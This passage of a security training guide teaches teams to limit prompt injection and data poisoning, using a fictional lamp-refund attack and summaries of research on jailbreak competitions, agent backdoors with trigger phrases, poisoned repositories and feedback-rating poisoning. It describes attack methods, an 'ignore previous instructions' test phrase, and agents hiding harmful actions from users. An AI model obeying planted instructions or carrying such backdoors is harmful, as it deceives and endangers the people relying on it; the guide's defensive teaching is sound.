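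She didn't know that the shop's managers sometimes waive the return rule by emailing the support address. The assistant has therefore handled real waivers that looked much like the customer's hidden paragraph. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in hiring software. An instruction to shortlist a candidate who lacks a required qualification is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator, but a valid exception if it comes from an administrator whose identity the system has confirmed. The wording may be identical, so the software has to check the sender's authority separately. The shop's assistant can't do this, so it proposes the refund.

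**The user**, a support worker, sees a request to refund £340 with the reason "Cracked on arrival, return waived". He has already approved 30 correct refunds that morning. The shop's previous refund system checked each order against the rules before showing it to him, and he assumes the new one does too. The screen doesn't display the email, and the hidden paragraph would have been invisible even if it did. He clicks "approve". The developer was relying on him to check the refund, but he thought her software had already checked it.

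**The data team** runs a program that turns each day's resolved emails into short help articles, so the assistant can answer similar questions more quickly. The team considers the article store safe because only the company's software can write to it. That night the program produces an article saying that customers can keep this model of lamp and still get a refund. The next week, the assistant finds the article and repeats the offer to customers whose lamps really are cracked.

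When an AI system saves its own output to the store it searches, a single prompt injection can become retrieval poisoning, and blocking the original sender will not stop it. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites an experiment on such systems in which the attack succeeded often, even with very little poisoned content.

**The security analyst** receives no alert, because her alerts cover malware and unusual logins. The email had no attachment or link for the mail scanner to check. The assistant issued the refund from its usual account, using a permission it was supposed to have, and the log shows that a human approved it. The analyst had assumed that the model's provider dealt with prompt injection. Two weeks later, finance asks why the shop is refunding so many lamps. The logs record each payment but not the text the assistant read, so she struggles to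 find the email that started the refunds.

Ordinary code that checked whether the warehouse had received the lamp would have stopped the first refund, whatever the email contained. Training the other three would still have been useful. The developer could have designed a better check if managers had told her about the waivers, and the support worker could have told her that his screen showed nothing he could check. She also needed to hear from the data team that customers' claims were ending up in help articles, because even with her check in place, somebody could send back a perfect lamp with a similar email and plant a false policy in the store.

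The story also makes a good group exercise. The trainer stops after each decision and asks everyone to write down what the person who made it is relying on others to do. The group then asks those others whether they do it. The discussion will probably be more useful if the trainer replaces the shop with the organisation's own product.

### Finding out what a team believes

Drawings are better than a questionnaire for discovering this kind of gap, because they can reveal assumptions that the organisers have not thought to ask about. The exercise below adapts the method that Bieringer and colleagues used in their interviews, which lasted 40 minutes on average.

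The organisers choose one real product and ask two or three people from each role to draw it. Everyone works alone so junior staff don't copy the senior engineer. The drawing should show where text comes from, what the model reads, what the assistant can do and where people check its work. The organisers don't mention prompt injection or poisoning yet, because they want to see what people think of for themselves.

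The organisers then ask everyone to mark the trust boundaries, the points where content from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. Someone who doesn't know the term can draw a red line wherever text an outsider may have written reaches something the company relies on. Beside each line, participants write who or what is supposed to stop a hostile message there. "The security team" is too vague, because the organisers need to know whom to ask.

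Next, the organisers describe one attack, such as the lamp email, and ask people to trace it in a different colour. Bieringer and colleagues also separated the attacks participants marked before seeing examples from those they marked afterwards. A boundary that appears only in the second colour suggests the person can follow an attack after a hint but might not think of it at work. If the boundary is still missing, the person may need to learn how that part of the product works before a lesson on attacking it makes sense.

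At the lighting shop, the developer might draw the email, the model and the refund tool, marking a boundary at the email but not at the help articles. The data team's drawing would show resolved emails flowing into the article store but might leave out refunds. The security analyst might put her only boundary at the mail scanner. The support worker might draw the assistant as a single box that checks orders before sending them to him. Each drawing reasonably describes one person's job, but the group needs to combine them to see the complete path from a stranger's email to next week's refunds.

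The comparison should concentrate on a few kinds of difference:

- sources of text or actions that only one role has drawn
- boundaries that one role has marked and another has left out
- checks that two roles each expect the other to perform
- words that people have used for different things, such as "backdoor"

Two people should score the drawings separately before discussing them. Bieringer and colleagues' coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 for drawings and 0.71 for interview transcripts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those coders were researchers who had refined their categories together, so a company's first attempt will probably be less consistent.

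Someone also needs to compare the drawings with the product's actual settings, permissions and data sources, because four people can wrongly agree that the assistant has no access to payment details.

For the most serious gap, the group can follow up with a bow-tie diagram. They write the unwanted event in the middle, such as "the assistant refunds an order that does not qualify". They list its possible causes and the controls that should prevent them on the left, and its consequences and the controls that should reduce the harm on the right. If the right-hand side is nearly empty, the team is relying almost entirely on prevention. Lee and colleagues used the diagram in interviews to find out what developers were doing, so their study doesn't show that it works as a teaching method.

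The organisers should use the results to decide what the course covers. If every drawing has a boundary at incoming email but none at the article store, they can spend less time on emails and more on provenance. If people have marked the right boundaries but disagree about who is responsible for protecting them, a manager needs to settle that before the course starts.

Organisers should be careful about treating a second set of drawings as proof that the course worked. Some of Bieringer and colleagues' participants said that the interview had made them more aware of attacks, so people may draw better diagrams the second time even if the course taught them nothing. Drawings of what people believe also don't show what they do. Bappy and colleagues' developers could explain security flaws and still leave security out of their prompts a few minutes later. It is therefore also worth watching a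 few people from each role do an ordinary task, such as connecting a new tool or approving a batch of refunds, without telling them beforehand which mistake to look for.

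## Training developers to limit prompt injection

The lighting shop lost money because a stranger's email could lead to a payment without a reliable check. A course for developers should teach them to find such paths before release and block them with something stronger than a rule in the system prompt. The syllabus below has five units. Researchers have tested many of the claims it teaches, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

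| Unit | What a developer should be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Map the paths | List everything the model reads and every action it can take, then mark each path from an untrusted source to a harmful action |
| 2. Judge the weak defences | Explain what a filter's test score leaves out, and work out what happens when the filter fails |
| 3. Limit the damage | Choose a design that closes a marked path, and say what usefulness it costs |
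| 4. Use coding agents safely | Run an agent on a stranger's code without exposing passwords or company data |
| 5. Attack and rebuild | Break a small application, rebuild it, and show that the attack no longer does harm |

### Unit 1: Map the paths from text to action

Learners start with a product they know. They list everything its model reads and, separately, everything the model's output can cause. Both lists are usually too short at first. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers could plant text in product reviews, code comments, configuration files and advertisements on web pages.

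When developers list the actions a model can take, they tend to omit anything that doesn't look like a tool. An ordinary reply can leak data if it contains an image whose web address includes private information, because some chat windows load images automatically, which sends the address to the attacker's server. Saving a document is also an action if the model may read that document later. Harmful actions can also look routine. In one competition scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

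Learners then draw a line from each untrusted source to each action it could influence. The lighting shop has at least three lines. A customer's email can lead to a refund, shape the reply to that customer, and become a help article that shapes replies to other customers.

For each line, learners ask what the action is, who is requesting it, whose data or interests it affects, who will receive the result, and who authorised the action. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) adapts these questions from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Asking who authorised the action would have exposed the shop's mistake, because nothing checked whether the waiver was real.

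The trainer tests this skill by handing out a description of an unfamiliar product in which one dangerous path runs through stored data. A learner who marks only the direct paths needs more practice.

### Unit 2: Why filters and firmer prompts are not enough

The evidence shows that a good model, a strict system prompt and a filter all help against prompt injection, but none is reliable enough to protect a payment. Many developers will start the training believing that any one of them can block the paths they have just drawn.

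Dziemian and colleagues' competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and then give the user a reply that didn't reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%.

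Even when only 0.5% of attempts succeed, attacks can still work in many scenarios. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the model results, which exclude four pilot scenarios, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

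The competition made some things easier for attackers than they are in real life. Attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often agents are compromised in practice.

Prompt injection is also more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets are probably much harder than others, but developers can't assume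 their product is one of the harder ones.

These were 2025 models. Newer results differ, but some attacks still succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which show that 3.77% of indirect attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, 19.6% of indirect attacks succeeded on average, and newer or more capable models were not consistently harder to fool. These percentages aren't comparable, because each test used its own attacks and tasks. Trainers should look for fresh figures before each course. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers repeated the public competition several times in 2026, most recently in August.

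Stricter wording in a system prompt delays attackers more than it stops them. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a system prompt and built an automated attacker that made ten attempts per round and learned from its failures. Rules such as "NEVER reveal credentials" failed in round 49. An input filter that combined banned phrases with a second language model lasted only 39 rounds. The best wording-based defence, which placed the security rules both before and after the rest of the prompt, failed in round 277. In most of these campaigns, the defence held for many rounds and then failed in a single round, so a short test would have made it look safe.

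Researchers found no leaks in six runs of 500 rounds when ordinary code blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Three of those runs also used the other defences. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.) The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the exact secrets, which is almost the same test that the filter applied. A reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter and still counted as safe. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems. The better lesson for developers is to keep secrets out of the prompt.

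Filters have the most trouble detecting attacks that read like ordinary messages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email the sender claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act, while in the other the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injection, could tell the emails apart. Each classifier's score was the chance that it rated a random email claiming permission as more suspicious than a random email from the other group. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

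These classifiers may still be useful for finding phrases like "ignore all instructions", which their makers trained them to detect. The lesson for developers is that an email alone doesn't show whether a claim of permission is true. When the researchers let a language model revise its emails after each failure, the model got an assistant to send unauthorised mail in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user.

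Training the model itself has mixed results. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training two small models to separate instructions from data. The trained models resisted about 80% to 85% of indirect attacks, up from less than 3%, but only about a third of direct and multi-turn attacks, where the attacker is the user and there is no boundary between instructions and data to enforce. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, where the user had asked only for a summary, a model trained to resist injection sent unauthorised replies to 88% of the emails that claimed permission, compared with 54% for the model it was based on.

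In a good exercise for this unit, learners start with a crude email attack and a filter that blocks it. They rewrite the attack as a polite, plausible claim and keep revising it until it gets through. The trainer then asks what fact outside the email would show that the claim is false, and where the company keeps that fact.

### Unit 3: Designs that limit the damage

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption that the model can be fooled. Its rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that apply this rule, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

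In the **action-selector** pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions, which ordinary code carries out. If a customer asks about a recent purchase, for example, the model selects "send a link to the last order" and the code sends it. Hostile text in the order record can't affect the model because the model never sees the result of the action. However, the developer has to foresee every useful request, and the model can't summarise or interpret the results.

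In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model lists all its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step, but it can change the wording of the email. The plan also needs to be narrow, because an agent allowed to find and move files could still move the wrong ones. This pattern doesn't suit tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

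In the **map-reduce** pattern, the application sends each document to a separate model call that has no tools. It accepts only a narrow answer from each call, such as yes or no, and then combines the answers. If an agent is collecting this month's invoices, for example, a hostile file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it couldn't make the agent send other files to a stranger. The pattern requires a task that can be split by document, and developers have to choose the permitted answers in advance.

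The **dual LLM** pattern uses one model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software keeps the second model's answer in a labelled variable and fills in the contents only when a tool runs. An agent can therefore send a message to an address found in a letter without the tool-using model seeing the letter. However, an attacker can still supply a false address, the tool-using model can't change its plan in response to the letter, and developers have more parts to build and maintain.

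In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the model writes a short program that calls tools and, where necessary, models that have no tool access. The program then runs on the untrusted data. This allows more complicated plans than a simple list of steps, and the data can't rewrite the program, although it can still corrupt the text passing through it. A database assistant built this way can't look at its results and decide to search again.

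With **context-minimisation**, the application deletes text from the prompt once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The application turns the question into a database search, removes the customer's message, and has the model write its answer from the search results alone. The instruction can still distort the search, but it is no longer in the prompt when the model writes the answer. A drawback is that the answer can't address anything the search left out.

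Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and applying least privilege to every agent. Their evidence is ten worked designs, not products they built and attacked. The argument for each pattern is strong because it depends on what the software is able to do, but a mistake in the code could make an attack possible again.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict isolation can also block legitimate work. An email that says "the department head has approved this" may be true, and an agent that ignores all such emails will fail at its job. In the simplest version of their argument, a genuine approval and a forged one look identical to the agent. If it acts on such emails with probability *p*, it obeys the forgery with probability *p* and rejects the genuine approval with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious reduces the first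 error only by increasing the second. To reduce both, the agent needs evidence that distinguishes the two emails. Some products may never face identical-looking cases, and developers can often provide the missing evidence by checking approvals against a record that the attacker can't change.

### Redesigning the refund assistant

The lighting shop's assistant, which proposes refunds after reading customers' emails, can use action-selector and context-minimisation with a set of ordinary checks between them.

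| Step | What it reads | What it can do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model sorts the email | The customer's email | Choose one of four request types and copy out an order number | Unusual requests have to go to a person |
| Ordinary code checks the request | Order, warehouse and waiver records | Propose a refund of the price paid, or decline | Managers have to record waivers in a system instead of emailing them |
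| A model writes the reply | The request type and the result of the checks | Send text to that customer | Replies can't respond to personal details in the email |

The sorting model can choose "refund for a damaged item", "delivery question", "return question" or "pass to a person". It has no refund tool and can't set an amount. At worst, a hidden instruction in the email can make the model select the wrong request type or the wrong order at this step. Developers must make it safe for a hostile customer to choose any request type or order, as they would on a web form.

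The code then makes the decisions that the old system left to the model. It requires the customer to log in and confirms that the order belongs to that account. It checks that the shop hasn't already refunded the order, and that the warehouse has received the lamp and recorded the damage. A manager can waive the return, but only by logging in and adding the waiver to the order. The refund goes to the original payment card. A support worker still approves the refund, on a screen that shows these records instead of a reason written by the model.

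Finally, the application deletes the email from the prompt and gives the other model call only the request type and the result. When the fraudulent customer claims that the £340 lamp doesn't have to be returned, the code finds neither a return nor a waiver, and the model explains how to return the lamp. No refund reaches the support worker, so the protection doesn't depend on his paying attention.

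The redesign doesn't fix the help articles that a program makes from customers' emails, so a person should check each one against the shop's policy before approving it. The redesign also doesn't stop a customer from damaging a lamp and returning it, but the shop would face that kind of fraud even without an AI model.

Learners should present their own redesign to someone who uses the product. For example, the support team may say that half of customers ask two questions in one email, so the sorting step needs to allow more than one request. If a learner can't name anything the new design makes harder, the design may not restrict much.

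### Unit 4: Use coding agents on untrusted repositories

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. Developers often use one on a repository (a shared collection of code) that somebody else wrote. The files may contain instructions aimed at the agent, or malicious code that the agent might run.

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how the developer's request changes the risk. The researchers planted malicious code in copies of 20 real repositories and asked a coding agent to do one of four common tasks. If the code ran, it sent the contents of a system file to a server they controlled. The main experiment had 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4, all in isolated test environments.

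| Task the developer requested | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The highest success rate is about 5.3 times the lowest, although the paper's abstract gives 4.5 times. The researchers put the malicious code in a configuration file for the project set-up task and in a test file for the other tasks, so the set-up result is not directly comparable with the rest.

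Running a test suite executes whatever code the test files contain, so a developer who ran the command by hand could have triggered the same code. The developer might have expected the agent to notice the code first, but it rarely did, apparently because it treated the test files as tools to use rather than something to inspect.

Written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, made the agent warn users more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. Warnings rose from about 10% to 15% of runs. Attacks succeeded in 22% of runs with the rules and 23% with no added instructions. Zhu and colleagues explain that a warning often came after the code had run.

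The wording of the request had a smaller effect, with attacks succeeding in 20.5% of runs with very short, vague requests and 25.8% with the standard wording. The paper gives two conflicting explanations: that the agent explored more and found the malicious code, or that it did less and never reached it. A detailed example supports the second, as the agent ran two test commands after a vague request and six after a standard one. Agents given vague requests also completed fewer tasks, so trainers shouldn't teach vagueness as a defence.

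The choice of agent software also made a large difference. With the same GPT-5.4 model and no added rules, attacks during test runs succeeded 44.7% of the time in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Every agent in the study could act without asking permission, so the results don't show how much human approval would have helped.

Approval has particular weaknesses in programming. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can reference a malicious package in the code instead of downloading it, and the developer may then install the package when the program fails to run. In their safest design, a separate model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. The coding agent sees only this list, so it loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

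Developers should learn to open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable container or virtual machine, which keeps the repository's programs away from the rest of the computer. This environment should hold no passwords, access keys or company files, and should block all internet connections except those the task needs. Developers can ask an AI agent to read and describe the installation scripts and test files before allowing it to run anything, but they shouldn't treat a clean report as proof that the repository is safe. They also need to review the agent's changes before copying them out, because code written inside the container can still do harm outside it.

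The study's method makes a good practical test. In a test file, the trainer hides a harmless script that tries to send a fake password to a local server. Learners ask an agent to run the tests, and the trainer checks the server's log to see whose environment allowed the password to be sent.

### Unit 5: Attack an application, then rebuild it

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a Portland State University course with exercises that trainers can reuse. Students first compare models and build simple applications, including one that searches documents. They then attack vulnerable applications. In the last and longest part, they use language models for security work such as explaining malicious code. This part is less relevant to a course on protecting products.

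In one exercise, students receive an assistant that answers questions about a database and can look up a user's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Its tools are so broad that a student can also tell it to delete the table of users. Students then work with a safer version whose only tool runs one fixed query and accepts only letters and numbers as a username. The tool sends its result straight to the user, much as in the action-selector pattern.

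This exercise works well because students see both the attack and the repair. The safer assistant can no longer delete anything, but the published code doesn't check who is asking, so anyone can still request another person's password hash. Trainers should have students find and fix this flaw themselves.

Another exercise demonstrates indirect prompt injection through a poisoned document. Students have an agent that can search a set of documents and run commands on a Linux computer. One document, about the Pokémon character Bulbasaur, contains a line that imitates the format the agent uses to request an action. When a user asks about Bulbasaur's abilities, the agent retrieves the document, runs the command in that line, and lists it as one of the abilities. The exercise as described ends there, but a developer course should continue until learners have removed the command tool or replaced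 it with a few safe functions, and confirmed that the agent can still answer the original question.

Students also complete online challenges from PortSwigger, a web security company, in which they plant an injection in a product review, misuse an agent's database access, and get an application to display harmful code produced by its model. In other exercises, they bypass safety restrictions and extract hidden system prompts.

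The course ran twice in 2024, and its slides, exercises and code are public. The paper reports no test of what students learned, no comparison with other students, and no later check of the software they built. Students measured how well language models performed on tasks with known answers, which evaluates the models, not the teaching. *From Texts to Shields* (2025) lists six lessons from the pilot course, including the need to verify a model's output, but these are also the instructors' conclusions. The curriculum is a good source of exercises, but there is no evidence yet that it makes developers build safer products.

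### How this teaching fails, and how to notice

A course built around example attacks may teach people to recognise only old attack strings. *CounterSteer* (2026) analyses a challenge in which some teams sent an identical email to two different models with the same defence. Emails that beat one model beat the other only 14.3% of the time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that had beaten the strongest model worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the others, but those that had beaten one of the weakest never worked on the strongest. If an old attack string works on a product, the product therefore has a problem, but if they all fail, the developer has learned little. Attack techniques stay useful for longer than specific strings, and *CounterSteer* found that fake conversation turns and fake tool requests worked across unrelated models.

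Developers who have memorised example attacks submit code for review with a list of banned phrases, or with tests that all contain some version of "ignore previous instructions". The reviewer should ask for a test in which the sender of an email politely claims that a manager has approved the request. An even better test bypasses the model by calling the refund function directly with a false order number or an excessive amount, and checks that the function rejects the request.

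Reviewers can spot too much trust in one filter more easily in a design review than in the code, where the filter may look like careful work. One sign is a design document that gives a detection rate but doesn't describe what happens when the filter misses an attack. The team may also have widened the assistant's permissions because the filter made them feel safe, or chosen the filter by testing it on the same kinds of attack that its makers used to develop it, a risk that *CounterSteer* also documents. The reviewer can cross the filter out on the diagram and ask what an attacker could now do. If the attacker could refund any order, the team needs another control. The filter is still worth keeping. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the prompt, though none exposed a complete secret.

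Some learners become good at attacking systems but never learn to redesign them. Capture-the-flag exercises encourage this if they end when somebody obtains the token. At work, such a developer may report a vulnerability and then try to fix it by adding a sentence to the system prompt. A reviewer can check the list of changed files, and if only the prompt has changed, the attack path from Unit 1 is still open. A real fix usually changes a tool, a permission or the route data takes through the system.

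Developers may also overcorrect. One who has just watched an agent run a stranger's command may restrict the next product so heavily that colleagues go back to an unapproved tool. Design reviews should therefore include ordinary requests as well as attacks. At the lighting shop, for example, a customer with a broken lamp and a properly recorded waiver should still get a refund.

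## Training data and model teams to prevent data poisoning

Data and model teams decide what a model learns from and what it searches. Their mistakes can take longer to undo than developers' mistakes, because a poisoned model may need retraining, while a developer can withdraw a model's permission in minutes. A course for these teams should therefore focus on deciding whether to accept new data and on preparing for cases where that decision turns out to be wrong.

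### Where poison gets in

| Entry point | Who may be able to tamper with it | Decision for a trained person |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Anyone who can post a comment or buy an expired domain | Whether the team needs this source, and which parts of each page to keep |
| Purchased or shared datasets | The supplier, its contractors, the owners of linked websites | Whether to accept the files, considering who made them and whether they match the published version |
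| Fine-tuning sets | Contributors, labelling staff, whoever ran the model that wrote the answers | Whose examples to use, and how many from any one source |
| User feedback | Every user | Which ratings may change the model |
| Retrieval stores | Employees, customers whose words somebody copies in, the assistant itself | Whether a document may enter the store, and who vouches for it |
| Downloaded models | Whoever trained or modified the model | Whether to use it at all, and with what permissions |

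Teams that scrape the web also collect text that outsiders have added to other people's pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a hostile comment would reach a training set. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with test ones in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the same kind of software that dataset builders use. About 72% of the test comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that a hostile comment could reach a training set through about 0.13% of all pages.

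At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Trying only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300, assuming every site accepted the comment and the crawler visited every page. A data team can prevent this by discarding comments during extraction, but this would also remove genuine discussions.

Some shared datasets are only lists of web addresses, which an attacker can poison by buying expired domains on the list. The domains are the attacker's main cost. In guidance issued with agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) estimates that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can also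 make edits just before a copy is made, leaving editors too little time to notice. Trained staff would use only a copy that a trusted party has checked.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a team to screen every example, but screening may miss poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love the United Kingdom and to answer thousands of ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted any answer that hinted at the country. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a question about what an API is. After fine-tuning on this set, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its answers to questions about its favourite things, compared with almost none after training on clean data. The attacker in these experiments had produced the entire dataset, as a seller of ready-made, model-written answers would.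 A buyer should ask which model wrote the answers and under what instructions, and refuse the set if the seller can't say.

The important decision for retrieval stores is whether a text has any authority on its subject. At the lighting shop, a trained data team would use customers' emails to find topics for help articles but take the facts from the shop's own policy.

Downloaded models may contain backdoors that don't show in their answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 date in its system prompt and an extra tool call that sent data to an outsider. The agent gave users the same answer with or without the trigger date, so a tester who read only the answers would miss the backdoor. Model teams should record every tool call during testing, and give a model of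 uncertain origin no access that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands.

### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. This made large models seem safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more to reach the same percentage. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

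The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They were trying to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

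The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. With the standard amount of data for its size, the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The attack on the larger dataset succeeded with 250 documents, so success did not depend on the percentage of data poisoned. Matching the smaller dataset's 0.0035% would have taken 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents.

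The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A data team should therefore be wary of a quality rule such as "99.9% of examples must be sound", which allows 100 bad examples in a set of 100,000 and 1,000 in a set of a million.

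The figure of 250 documents comes from one simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Some data preparation might also remove the gibberish. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text before training, this kind of attack no longer worked, but about two-thirds of planted false claims remained. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the study doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

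A later experiment came closer to an attack of that kind. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned text looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, but it stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" called for a particular command. That command would download and run any program the attacker chose.

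The researchers gave the largest agent about 1,000 requests containing such paths and let it try each one 32 times. It produced the command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, it did so for 10.5%. The attack was more effective on larger models.

However, 0.1% of the training data amounted to about 500,000 short documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, but only in a single training run with the weaker symbol trigger. In that run, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests. A rate that low could still help an attacker with many potential victims, but it makes the attack much less reliable than the gibberish backdoor.

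Other kinds of poisoning do depend on the percentage of data that is poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about as much effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that damage to a model's general ability to predict text grew with the share of corrupted data. These results suggest that, roughly, a backdoor with a distinctive trigger depends on the number of poisoned examples, while a broad change in a model's opinions or quality depends on their share. Data teams should record both and should not treat either as a safe limit.

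### Poisoning through user feedback

Many companies ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and later train on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use these ratings to poison a model, even though the model, not the user, writes the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true sentence for heads or a false one for tails, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false sentence appears. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may come to prefer the false sentence even when nobody mentions a coin.

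The researchers simulated the attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 ratings, 200 of them hostile. One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa. Before the attack, the model chose the false answer to two-option questions 5% of the time. This rose to 51% after the attack, or 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

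The model seldom gave false facts when it had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 hostile ratings, 60% of the programs the model wrote for open-ended coding tasks skipped a check on a website's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

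The paper also says that the attack had comparable effects with a second training method, DPO, but its figures for DPO are much lower, at about 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. The risk may therefore depend heavily on how a company uses its ratings.

Trained staff should exclude ratings from conversations in which the user dictated the answer. They should also limit how many ratings one account can contribute, though an attacker with many accounts could get around this limit. On subjects where a false answer could do harm, someone should check the answer before the team trains on it. These recommendations are based on how the attack works, not on a trial.

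### A procedure for handling data

The May 2025 guidance covers topics from encryption to the disposal of old drives. A team can turn the parts on poisoning into six steps to follow whenever it adds data or retrains a model. Learners should be able to name the gaps in each step.

1. Record provenance. For every batch, write down where it came from, who collected it and what has changed since. The guidance recommends a signed log that people can add to but not alter. An accurate log doesn't make the source honest, and a supplier can lie about how it made a dataset. The log is most useful after an attack, when the team has to find everything else that came from the same place.

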